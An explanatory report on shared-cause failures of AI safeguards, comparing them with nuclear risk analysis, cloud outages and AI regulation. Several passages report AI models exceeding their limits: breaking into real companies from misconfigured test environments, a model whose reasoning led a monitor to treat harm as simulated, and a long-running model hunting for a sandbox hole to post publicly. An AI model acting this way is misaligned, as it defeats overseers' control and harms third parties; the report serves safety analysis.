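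The internal model stopped, but this was less reassuring than it first appeared. When investigators replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed away within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. But when they gave it a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four steps of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times in January, but a fault in Anthropic's own test software prevented this, so both Anthropic's software and Irregular's environment failed.

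The models' reasoning could also defeat a safeguard. Anthropic later tested new monitors that check what models write while they work for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated, which made the written reasoning a coupling factor between the model and the system checking it. Other new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

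Google reported better behaviour from Gemini. Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, as saying that the model stopped in all three cases. It had already gained access by then, and Google has not published transcripts that would let outsiders compare Gemini's conduct with Claude's.

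Some of the same behaviour appeared in a separate test that did not have Irregular's fault. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave models internet access for a cybersecurity exercise, but did not tell them exactly how they could use it. OpenAI reports 19 events in which models exceeded their authorised scope, two involving its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. Institute staff noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour. In both tests, the operators had left the models' limits unclear and switched off their usual cybersecurity filters.

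Anthropic's newer models did better in simulations of the incidents, though not well. In one exercise, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

### Whether a dependency review would have found it

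The most useful question before testing would have been what evidence showed that no machine in the exercise could reach the internet. Asking Irregular whether the environment was isolated would not have been enough, because after a mistaken yes, nobody would have checked further. Someone also had to check every machine the model could reach, since a test from the model's starting machine might have found the direct connection but missed the routes through other machines.

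Anthropic had removed the usual filters, and it later acknowledged that this was safe only if the environment was properly contained. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Fault-tree analysts would have marked an error in that configuration as a single failure that could defeat the containment.

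The company was already looking for security weaknesses. In early April it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The analysis had plenty of staff, but its scope was too narrow because it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. At least some of the incidents happened during or after April.

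OpenAI had the same reason to ask, because it had also reduced the filters and expected isolation. Google and Meta have published too little about their arrangements to tell how far they relied on the network barrier. Irregular was in the best position to find the fault because it built the environments. It also considers controlled internet access necessary for some realistic tests, so it had an obvious reason to check which tests were online.

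A network check could have found an open connection before any model used it. Watching for bad behaviour would have been a much less efficient way to find the fault. If reviewers had read a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, they would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six that caused harm. If they had read 10%, the chance would still have been less than 50%.

Anthropic now asks partners to verify isolation before every evaluation and to let the model try to escape under close supervision. It also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable, and to give the model instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that it has no access. Such an instruction is better because it still applies if the network is misconfigured.

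One developer's review could have found the open connection without revealing that competitors depended on it too. Each developer presumably knew that it used Irregular, but only Irregular necessarily knew which customers had used each environment. A commentator in SC Media proposes that evaluators record the environment version, network policy and safeguards for each run. If they later find a fault, they could then tell every customer whose tests used that configuration.

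### Why the common cause was slow to emerge

Separate disclosures explain only part of the delay, because no developer appears to have recognised the problem from January until 23 July. If Anthropic had investigated the January run at the time, including the model's repeated attempts to quit, it could have warned Irregular months before Gemini's break-ins in May.

The connection between three of the developers became public fairly soon after Anthropic found its incidents. Anthropic named Irregular on 30 July, and OpenAI named it five days later and mentioned related incidents at other companies. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* reports that Meta attributed its incident to a configuration error by the same firm. By 9 August, The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) had described the contractor as a single point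 of failure.

The full extent took longer to emerge. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other customers (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The following week, it wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had known about its incidents since late July but did not confirm them until 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure.

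ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had thought a public announcement unnecessary because its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a poor reason to withhold information about a supplier, though it may be a defensible judgement about Gemini if the model did stop by itself. Other organisations may depend on the same environment even if their models behave differently. Irregular had told the affected developers privately, but outsiders had to work out how many systems the fault had reached from separate company announcements, each about that company's own model.

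### Cloud and network outages

AI products that seem independent can also fail together if they rely on the same cloud service. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost access to an important database service in its northern Virginia region. Perplexity, an AI search service, went down, and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had problems. The database recovered in about three hours, but related failures continued into the following afternoon.

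Amazon's account of the outage describes a common-cause failure inside a redundant system. Three copies of a program ran independently in separate data-centre zones, but all of them updated the same records, which listed the network addresses that customers used to reach the database. One copy fell behind and replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, leaving no addresses. None of the copies could repair the damage, so engineers had to do it by hand.

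AWS customers knew that they depended on the company, and the Virginia region had suffered serious outages before. The timing fault in Amazon's software had gone undetected until then, but a customer could plan for the loss of the region without knowing what would cause it, for example by keeping a working copy of its service elsewhere.

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which protects websites and directs traffic to them, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. Someone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both at once, even though different companies build the models. According to Cloudflare, the failures began at 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal by 17:06.

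The cause was a routine change to database permissions. It put duplicate entries into a file that Cloudflare's software uses to tell people from bots, and the file grew beyond a fixed limit. Cloudflare copied the file across its network, and the file crashed the newer version of the company's traffic software. The older version kept running but misidentified visitors as bots, so some websites turned away real people. Both versions failed, in different ways, because they received the same bad file.

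OpenAI and Anthropic would have known that they used Cloudflare, and an attentive user could have learned it from the verification pages Cloudflare sometimes displays. Cloudflare had not foreseen that its own file could exceed the limit. It had set that limit well above normal use and treated a file from its own systems as safe.

These outages mainly stopped AI services from answering, which is usually safer than carrying on without filters, as the hypothetical chatbot might.

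### Copied code

Programs that run on separate servers can have the same fault because they share code. In November 2025, Oligo Security reported a weakness it called "ShadowMQ" in several programs for running AI models. The programs received data from other machines in an unsafe way, which could let someone with access to the connection run commands on the server.

Oligo's researchers first found it in Meta's Llama Stack, and Meta fixed it in October 2024. They then carried out what was in effect an extent-of-condition review across companies, and found nearly identical code in other projects, including vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. SGLang's developers acknowledged in a code comment that they had adapted the file from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

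Several projects had fixed the weakness by the time Oligo published its findings, but Oligo described SGLang's repairs as incomplete and said that Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable. Oligo reported vulnerabilities that made a common-cause failure possible, but did not claim that one attack had compromised all these programs.

The programmers who copied the code knew where it came from, and some recorded it. Companies using the programs would have had more trouble finding the connection, because an inventory of software packages would list vLLM and SGLang as separate products without showing that they shared some code. A company that used one as a backup for the other could have had the same vulnerability in both. When a project fixes code that others have copied, its maintainers also need to tell them, but often nobody has a complete list of who they are.

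### The San Francisco power cut

Driverless cars can also fail together because of something outside their software. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 PG&E customers and darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The blackout produced so many of these requests at once that some cars waited too long for an answer.

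The remote workers were a coupling factor. Suppose 800 cars each need help once every four hours, which makes 200 requests an hour. If a blackout makes each car ask every 20 minutes, the workers get 2,400 requests an hour. A team that can handle twice the normal number would fall far behind, even if every car and worker did exactly what the company had planned.

Waymo knew about both dependencies beforehand, since it had programmed the cars to handle dark signals and to ask for confirmation. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller. It had apparently not planned for so many cars needing them at once. After the blackout, it said it would give the cars more information about regional power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. That should reduce requests, though a different citywide problem could still overload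 the same team.

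## Correcting forward estimates with incident records

The chatbot's β of 0.1 was a guess that a developer can improve once similar safeguards have a record of failures. An analyst can enter a single incident into the risk model to calculate how close it came to serious harm, or use counts from many incidents to revise the model's estimates.

### How close an incident came

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, scores reactor incidents through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The idea came from a committee that reviewed Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study. In 1978, the committee recommended that analysts apply the study's methods to potentially significant events as they occurred (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2024).

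Staff at Idaho National Laboratory read the event reports filed by plants and screen out about 85%. For most of the events that still look serious after a closer review, an analyst marks whatever failed as failed in the NRC's risk model of the plant and recalculates the probability of core damage. The analyst usually leaves equipment that worked at its normal probability of failure, because it could have failed. The event is a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least 1 in a million, though at some plants the threshold is higher for events that shut down the reactor. If a part was broken but nothing else went wrong, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

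*Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (Hunter, 2021) analyses a storm that hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020. Winds of more than 100 miles an hour damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. The reactor shut down automatically, and two emergency diesel generators ran the safety equipment for about 25 hours. Debris from the storm also entered the water that cools the generators. It clogged the strainer on one of the two cooling lines, and operators opened a bypass. The other strainer collected debris too but stayed within its limit.

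| What happened | Change to the risk model |
|---|---|
| The storm cut off outside power | Probability of a weather-related power loss: 1 |
| One strainer clogged | That strainer: failed |
| The diesel fire pump was under maintenance | Pump: unavailable unless operators restore it |
| Outside power stayed off for about a day | Recovery within 12 hours: failed |
| Debris reached both strainers | Share of strainer failures that affect both: 0.126 |

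Finally, Hunter replaced the strainers' usual alpha factors for common-cause failure, which cover all causes, with factors for environmental causes, because these fitted the storm better.

The mean probability of core damage was 8 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,250, with a 90% range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. About a third of this came from a scenario in which both generators failed, two further cooling systems failed, and nobody restored power within 30 minutes. Outside power stayed off far longer than that, but both generators kept running, and one of the two cooling systems kept the reactor supplied with water. The NRC's inspectors found no violations of more than minor significance, so a reviewer who looked only for mistakes might not have studied the event further. Yet the event was one of only two at American plants from 2015 to 2024 with an estimated probability of core damage of 1 in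 10,000 or higher.

The score depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Hunter gave the plant credit for portable pumps and generators that staff could have brought in. Without that credit, the score would have been about ten times as high. The chances that staff would make mistakes with this equipment were placeholder values, and multiplying them by five more than doubled the score. The score also measures the risk once the storm had struck, so it isn't an annual risk. If such a storm hit the plant once a century, the annual risk from storms like it would be about 1 in 125,000.

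### Scoring an incident with the chatbot

Suppose the chatbot's input filter misses a harmful request, and the service crashes before the other two safeguards can act. Nobody is harmed, but the developer wants to know how likely it was that all three would have missed the request. The answer depends on why the filter missed it. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, describe three ways to treat the remaining components after one has failed. With a miss rate of 1% for each safeguard and a β of 0.1, they give very different results:

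| What the analyst assumes | Chance that the other two also miss |
|---|---|
| The fault affected only the input filter | About 1 in 900 |
| The cause may be shared | About 1 in 10 |
| The cause is shared and affects all three | Certain |

The middle figure is β. If a tenth of the filter's misses come from a cause that defeats every safeguard, then a miss of unknown origin has a 10% chance of having such a cause.

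An analyst can use a post-incident review to choose the right row, and often a test is enough. If the developer sends the same request through the other two safeguards and both reliably stop it, the first row applies. Bäckström and colleagues describe a similar feature in their risk-monitoring software. After a pump fails, the operator can record successful tests of the related pumps, and the software then stops treating the failure as possibly shared.

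This calculation ends when a dangerous answer reaches a user. A full equivalent of the nuclear programme would also need a model of what happens next, such as whether the user could act on the answer. Nobody can yet check such models against outcomes, so a score like "1 in 1,250" for an AI incident would be much less reliable than Hunter's.

### Updating β from a record of failures

An analyst who wants to revise β starts with a probability distribution that expresses the original guess, called the prior. A convenient choice is the beta distribution (its name has nothing to do with the beta factor), written Beta(a, b), with mean a/(a + b). It works like a tally of a shared failures and b unshared ones. Beta(1, 9) has a mean of 0.10 and carries as much weight as ten past failures, one of them shared. If the record then shows n failures, of which s had a shared cause, the revised distribution,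 called the posterior, is

$$\text{Beta}(a + s,\; b + n - s)$$

Suppose 4 of 10 recorded failures had a shared cause. The posterior for β is Beta(5, 15), with a mean of 5/20 = 0.25. The chatbot's estimated joint miss rate rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 400. With only ten failures, the 95% interval for β is still wide, from about 0.09 to 0.46.

The estimate depends on the prior's weight as well as its mean. If the developer had started with Beta(10, 90), which also has a mean of 0.10 but counts as 100 past failures, the same record would give 14/110, or about 0.13. A prior that strong needs supporting evidence that AI developers rarely have.

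The alpha-factor model works the same way but with more categories. *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, by O'Connor and Mosleh, describes a version in which the analyst keeps separate tallies of events that disabled one component, two components and so on, and adds each new event to the right tally. The earlier log had 94 single failures, 4 double and 2 triple. If the next ten events are 7 single, 1 double and 2 triple, α₃, the share of triple failures, rises from 2/100 (0.02) to 4/110 (about 0.036).

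### One cause, four reports

Analysts can easily get the update wrong if one supplier fault caused all four shared failures and four companies reported them separately. An analyst who doesn't know about the supplier will record four unrelated failures. Another may assume the similar reports are duplicates and keep only one.

| How the analyst records the four reports | Shared failures | Posterior | Mean β |
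|---|---|---|---|
| Four failures with one shared cause | 4 of 10 | Beta(5, 15) | 0.25 |
| Four unrelated failures | 0 of 10 | Beta(1, 19) | 0.05 |
| One failure, after deleting "duplicates" | 0 of 7 | Beta(1, 16) | 0.06 |

Both mistakes cut the estimate to about a quarter of the correct value or less. They also put β below the original guess of 0.10, so evidence of a shared failure makes the system look safer. An analyst who recorded the four reports as unrelated would put the chatbot's joint miss rate at about 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 400.

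Even with the correct entry, the formula overstates how much the analyst has learned, because it treats the ten failures as ten separate pieces of evidence about β. Four of them came from one fault, and there may have been four only because that supplier had four customers. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than 0.09 to 0.46. A better record would have a single entry for the fault, with the number of systems exposed to it and the number affected, which is roughly how the alpha-factor model counts events.

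Nuclear records can also count one failure more than once. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page explains that staff evaluate event reports for each reactor unit. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) shows that one diesel generator failure at the two-unit Susquehanna plant therefore counted as two of the ten precursors in 2024. Counting it twice is reasonable for measuring the danger to each reactor, but someone estimating how often generators fail would have to count it once.

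A developer deciding whether to share a testing contractor with competitors should probably count the break-ins through Irregular's test environments as one isolation failure that affected four customers.

### Failures missing from the record

Under-reporting can bias the estimate of β in either direction. American plants usually don't have to report the failure of one component if its duplicate still works, so an analyst who relied only on event reports would see too few single failures and overestimate β. The same could easily happen with AI. If one filter misses a request but the next one stops it, nobody is harmed and the failure may never reach an incident database. If the records of ten failures left out another 20 that each affected only one safeguard, the posterior should be Beta(5, 35), with a mean of 0.125 instead of 0.25.

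Incident records also undercount shared failures. A company may not know that its supplier caused the problem, or may prefer not to name the supplier, so its report looks like an isolated failure. This makes the β estimated from the records too low. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Mandatory reporting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Nine of the ten precursors in 2024 came from the 165 event reports that plants filed that year. The tenth, a generator failure at the Waterford plant, had no event report, and the NRC counted it because of an inspection finding. AI developers have no comparable inspectors, so a voluntary record of their failures is likely to have larger gaps.

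### How much use lies behind the record

An analyst can estimate β from a count of failures alone, but to estimate how often shared failures happen, the analyst also needs to know how much people used the system. If users sent a million harmful requests and ten got past all the safeguards, the joint miss rate is 1 in 100,000, but the same ten out of 100 million would make it 1 in 10 million.

The NRC can calculate how often precursors occur because it knows how many reactors are running. Outsiders seldom know how many requests a chatbot receives, let alone how many are harmful. Without the number of requests, a rise in reported incidents could mean that the system has become less safe, more people are using it, or journalists have become more interested. Anthropic's disclosure of six harmful runs among 141,006 was more useful than most because it included the total number of runs.

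### From one model to its successor

The nuclear methods assume that the ratio of shared to single failures carries over from one system to another. O'Connor and Mosleh list this assumption among the limitations of such models. It is a bigger problem for AI, because a new model may behave differently in ways that change the ratio.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident with an internally used model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI told the model to post its results on a public benchmark only to an internal Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post there. Earlier models had failed to find such a hole and given up. A long record of their behaviour would have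 made the sandbox look safer than it was, because none of them had tried hard enough to find the hole.

An analyst can give the old record less weight by multiplying its counts by a number between 0 and 1. If the 4 shared and 6 unshared failures all came from the previous model, a multiplier of 0.25 reduces them to 1 and 1.5. The posterior is then Beta(2, 10.5), with a mean of 0.16. There is no established way to choose the multiplier.

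It would be better to sort the record by cause and keep whatever still applies. O'Connor and Mosleh's method does this by estimating a separate alpha factor for each coupling factor. In their example, the share of failures that affect both pumps is 0.039 when the pumps have the same maintenance team and location, and about 0.001 when they have only an installation procedure in common. A developer who replaced the chatbot's base model could drop the failures that came from the old model but keep those caused by the contractor's labels, as long as both filters still use those labels. However, the records are seldom detailed enough for this. According to Bäckström and colleagues, even the Idaho database doesn't classify causes well enough to support a related method, so analysts mostly use the ordinary alpha-factor model.

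Another option is to repeat the incident on the new system. *Duane Arnold Derecho* (Leech, 2022) describes how NRC analysts ran a similar storm through the risk models of eight other plants, rather than assuming that those plants had the same 1 in 1,250 chance of core damage as Duane Arnold. Plants did better if, for example, they had an extra generator that didn't need the same cooling water, or if operators could bypass a clogged strainer. OpenAI similarly replayed situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. A replay with a successor model would show whether the old failure still happens, but not which new failures the successor introduces.

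### Which method should lead

Each method improves the other, but a developer still has to decide how much analysis to finish before release and how much to leave to experience. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for experience in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He argued that people become safer through trial and error, accepting small dangers and learning from them to avoid large ones. He opposed what he called "trial without error", the demand that people solve the problems a technology might cause before they introduce it. If people try fewer things, they make fewer mistakes to learn from, and unforeseen dangers stay hidden.

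Precautions can also be risky. According to the website Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky argued that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead people to replace it with one they know much less about. A developer who replaces a familiar filter to reduce β could run the same risk, because the new filter has no failure record. Precautions also cost money, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding them. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), an earlier article by Wildavsky and a co-author in Public Interest, contrasts the limited number of evils that appear with the "potentially limitless" nightmares that might.

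In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the Three Mile Island accident refuted his view that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". His letter was dated four days after the accident began. The accident raises problems for both sides. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse was the kind of small error that trial and error depends on, and it clearly revealed the danger, but the operators of other plants never learned from it.

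OpenAI makes a similar case for AI under the name "iterative deployment". *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first artificial general intelligence as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, where developers can make each system safe by learning from the one before. The July 2026 statement about the long-running model is more guarded. It says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that release should be limited and monitored, with safeguards that can intervene and a way to pause or reverse it. Before restoring limited access to that model, OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions.

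The opposing argument is that people can learn by trial only if errors are small, visible and reversible, and a shared failure may be none of these. Ten hospitals using unrelated systems can learn from the first one to fail, but not if they all rely on one base model and the same event triggers its fault everywhere at once. For example, an oversized file at Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and Claude on the same morning.

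Supporters of trial and error can reply that failures with one cause need not happen at the same time. The break-ins through Irregular's environments were spread over several months, which left time for a warning after the one in January, but that break-in was not visible to anyone who could have acted on it. Supporters can also point out that forward analysis had failed to find the open connections. But it could have taken little effort in this case, because checking a network connection doesn't require anyone to imagine every possible disaster.

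Supporters can also reply that a limited release keeps errors small. Suppose a fault causes harm once in a million uses and staff need a week to notice and fix it. With 10 million uses a day, that week brings about 70 harmful events. If the developer first releases the system to 1% of users, the expected number is less than one. But the first event would take about ten days to appear on average, so the trial has to run for weeks to be useful. A limited release may also miss a fault that an attacker is saving for later, or one that appears only when demand is high, as with Waymo's remote workers.

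The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI now attributes its reluctance to release its 2019 model GPT-2 to "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, replied that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. If he is right, starting small is part of iterative deployment, and a developer who skips that step can't claim the benefits of the method.

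Reversing an error is harder than stopping it. OpenAI quickly withdrew what its model had posted on GitHub, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the technique, and six later record submissions cited it. This was harmless, but a leaked password or a recipe for a pathogen would have been just as hard to take back. Developers can also be slow to notice an error. OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files on the same day that it published its July statement. By then the attack had gone on for days, and earlier warnings had not stopped it.

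In a 1978 article, Wildavsky accepts that people need to anticipate dangers when the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe. The disagreement is mostly about which systems are like that. Trial and error worked fairly well for the flattering version of GPT-4o, because users noticed the problem within days and OpenAI could restore the old version on its own servers. It works poorly for a model whose weights anyone can download, or for hacking tests with the filters switched off, where the first error may already be a break-in. In those cases, most of the analysis has to happen before the release or the test.

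A developer can sometimes change which case applies by updating one customer a week before the rest. A fault that appears quickly will then affect that customer first, and the others will have a few days to stop the update. If the developer updates all its customers at once, a bad update reaches them all before any of them can warn the others.

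## What regulators require before and after release

The AI laws of 2025 and 2026 require large developers to assess the gravest risks from their models and report the worst incidents, so some analysis before release is now a legal duty. The most relevant rule for shared failures, though, is a policy of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on software faults that could disable several reactor safety systems at once. None of the AI laws addresses shared failures as directly.

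### The nuclear policy on shared software faults

Concern about common-cause failures in reactor protection systems dates to the mid-1960s, according to *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), a request from NRC staff to the agency's commissioners. Reactor owners began proposing digital systems in the 1970s, which added the danger of shared software defects.

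According to the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), which its reviewers use, only fairly simple digital systems can be fully tested, because complex ones can fail in too many ways. Reviewers therefore treat redundant parts as possibly vulnerable if they have identical designs, requirements, or software, or if they have unidentified dependencies.

The commissioners set the policy in 1993 and revised it in 2023. Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, gives the current version, which has four points. Each has a rough counterpart for the hypothetical chatbot with three safeguards:

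| A nuclear applicant must | The chatbot's developer would have to |
|---|---|
| Assess whether the plant's layers of defence are numerous and varied enough to cope with shared digital failures | Draw up the dependency table and the fault tree |
| Analyse each postulated shared failure, using realistic assumptions, a risk model or both | Assume that the base model has a blind spot and work out what gets through |
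| Show that the failure is reasonably preventable, that something would limit its effects, or that it adds little risk | Show that something else would stop the dangerous answers, or that they would do little harm |
| Provide independent displays and manual controls for the most critical functions | Give staff a way to watch the chatbot and shut it off that doesn't rely on the base model |

If a shared failure would add significantly to the plant's risk, and the applicant can't show that other measures are adequate, the applicant must provide a "diverse means" of keeping the plant safe. This can be existing equipment, it can perform a different function from the system that failed, and a person can operate it by hand if there is enough time. But the applicant must document why the same fault is unlikely to disable it. For the chatbot, a filter from another company wouldn't qualify without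 such evidence, such as joint test results.

Until 2023, the policy required a diverse means whenever a shared failure could disable a safety function. Applicants can now argue from risk instead, but Dorman limited these arguments. There was too little experience to estimate the probability of shared digital failures reliably, so NRC staff could not approve a numerical argument that good design had made one unlikely in the most important systems. They could accept a bounding assessment, in which the applicant assumes a deliberately high probability of failure and shows that the plant's overall risk would still rise very little.

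For the chatbot, this would mean setting β to 1 and asking whether the consequences would be tolerable. A developer that claimed a β of 0.01 because its engineers were careful would fail this test.

The amount of work reviewers expect depends on how important the system is. The system that shuts down the reactor needs a detailed assessment, while the chiller that cools the control room needs a less rigorous one. If several systems are connected, reviewers hold all of them to the standard for the most important one. AI companies could use a similar rule. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents reached one another through a package repository that presumably nobody had classified as a safety system.

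An AI regulator couldn't copy all of the NRC's policy. The NRC can refuse a licence, whereas most AI developers don't need one. Nuclear applicants also analyse shared failures against a standard list of accidents, and nobody has such a list for a general-purpose chatbot. But a developer can still take the central step, which is to assume that the shared part has failed and show what protection remains, without a failure record.

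### Three laws on advanced AI

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Providers must test these models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Many large developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to comply.

Measure 3.3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter calls for developers to model systemic risks by analysing scenarios of how harm could occur, using methods that are at least state of the art. This is probably the closest AI law comes to the forward analysis that nuclear applicants do. A regulator could cite the measure against a developer who multiplied the miss rates of three safeguards as if they were independent, but the measure does not explicitly require developers to test for dependence.

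California's SB 53 leaves developers more freedom. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the largest developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million and extremely large training runs) must publish a safety protocol, and a transparency report for each model they release. They must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law prescribes no particular standards for this work, so a developer could presumably comply while assuming that its safeguards fail independently.

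Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California State Assembly. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. Removing contractors could make shared failures harder to find, because staff at a contractor such as Irregular, whose faulty test environments affected four developers, may be the first to see a fault that several clients share.

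New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, say it requires safety protocols, testing and incident reports, and creates an agency called DIGIT to enforce them. They criticise the law for choosing which models to cover by training cost and computing power, because this misses dangerous agents that people build on smaller models.

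Matias and Zhang also want reports from the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model can't see what happens on other people's computers. Such reports would help trace failures to a shared base model. If ten companies build products on one open model and each sees a single failure, only someone who collects all ten reports is likely to suspect the model.

| Law | Before release | What developers must report | Deadline | In effect |
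|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Test the model; model, assess and reduce systemic risks | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report | Critical safety incidents, such as a death after loss of control of a model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
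| New York RAISE Act | Adopt safety protocols and testing procedures | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |

### Demands from the White House

No federal law in the United States imposes comparable duties. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits. The law firm Arnold & Porter's briefing *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary but says they could shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that didn't sign.

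The government became stricter in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which failed to load. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had announced a few days earlier, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm.

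RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report, says the Force called this a mandatory national security duty and warned that it would not tolerate late reports. The Force named no penalties, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that it did not explain how anyone would check compliance. The demand therefore seems to rest mainly on political pressure. At its first formal meeting, the Force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published their voluntary practices for incident response.

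Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI Task Force, said officials would not just wait for companies to vouch for their own work. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify the results, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a December report from the Czech site iDNES.cz, says the companies have promised to create internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee is due to first meet by 31 January 2027 and will assess whether the companies are keeping to the accord.

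An outside auditor may notice a dependency that a developer has overlooked. But several developers may hire the same auditor, as four did with Irregular, and a gap in that auditor's methods would then be a shared failure too.

### Failures that developers share with one another

None of these rules clearly requires a developer to look for causes of failure that it shares with competitors. Each developer assesses its own models and reports its own incidents. A regulator who receives all the reports could spot a common supplier if the reports name it. Outsiders will find this harder. California's incident reports go to the state, not the public, and the state must anonymise and aggregate the information in the annual summaries it will publish from 2027.

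Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information privately with one another about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, and it is unclear how much the companies use it.

The four named companies are the same four whose models broke into real systems from Irregular's test environments. The agreement seems to have been meant for flaws like an open internet connection in a hacking test, yet according to public accounts, the other developers got the warning through Irregular. That warning came very late by the standard of the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, whose *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that managing such risks requires "timely notification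 of actionable information to the right sets of actors".

### How financial regulators track shared suppliers

Financial regulators have gone further, because they have long worried about many banks depending on one supplier. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the G20 countries, named reliance on a few AI suppliers as a vulnerability. It also warned that firms using the same models and data may make more similar trading, lending and pricing decisions. In October 2025, it suggested indicators for monitoring these dependencies, though it cannot compel any country to use them.

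The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned in April 2025 that if many banks rely on models with a common weakness, they may all underestimate the same risk and lend too much. British regulators can make rules for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability, but only after the Treasury has designated them. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any.

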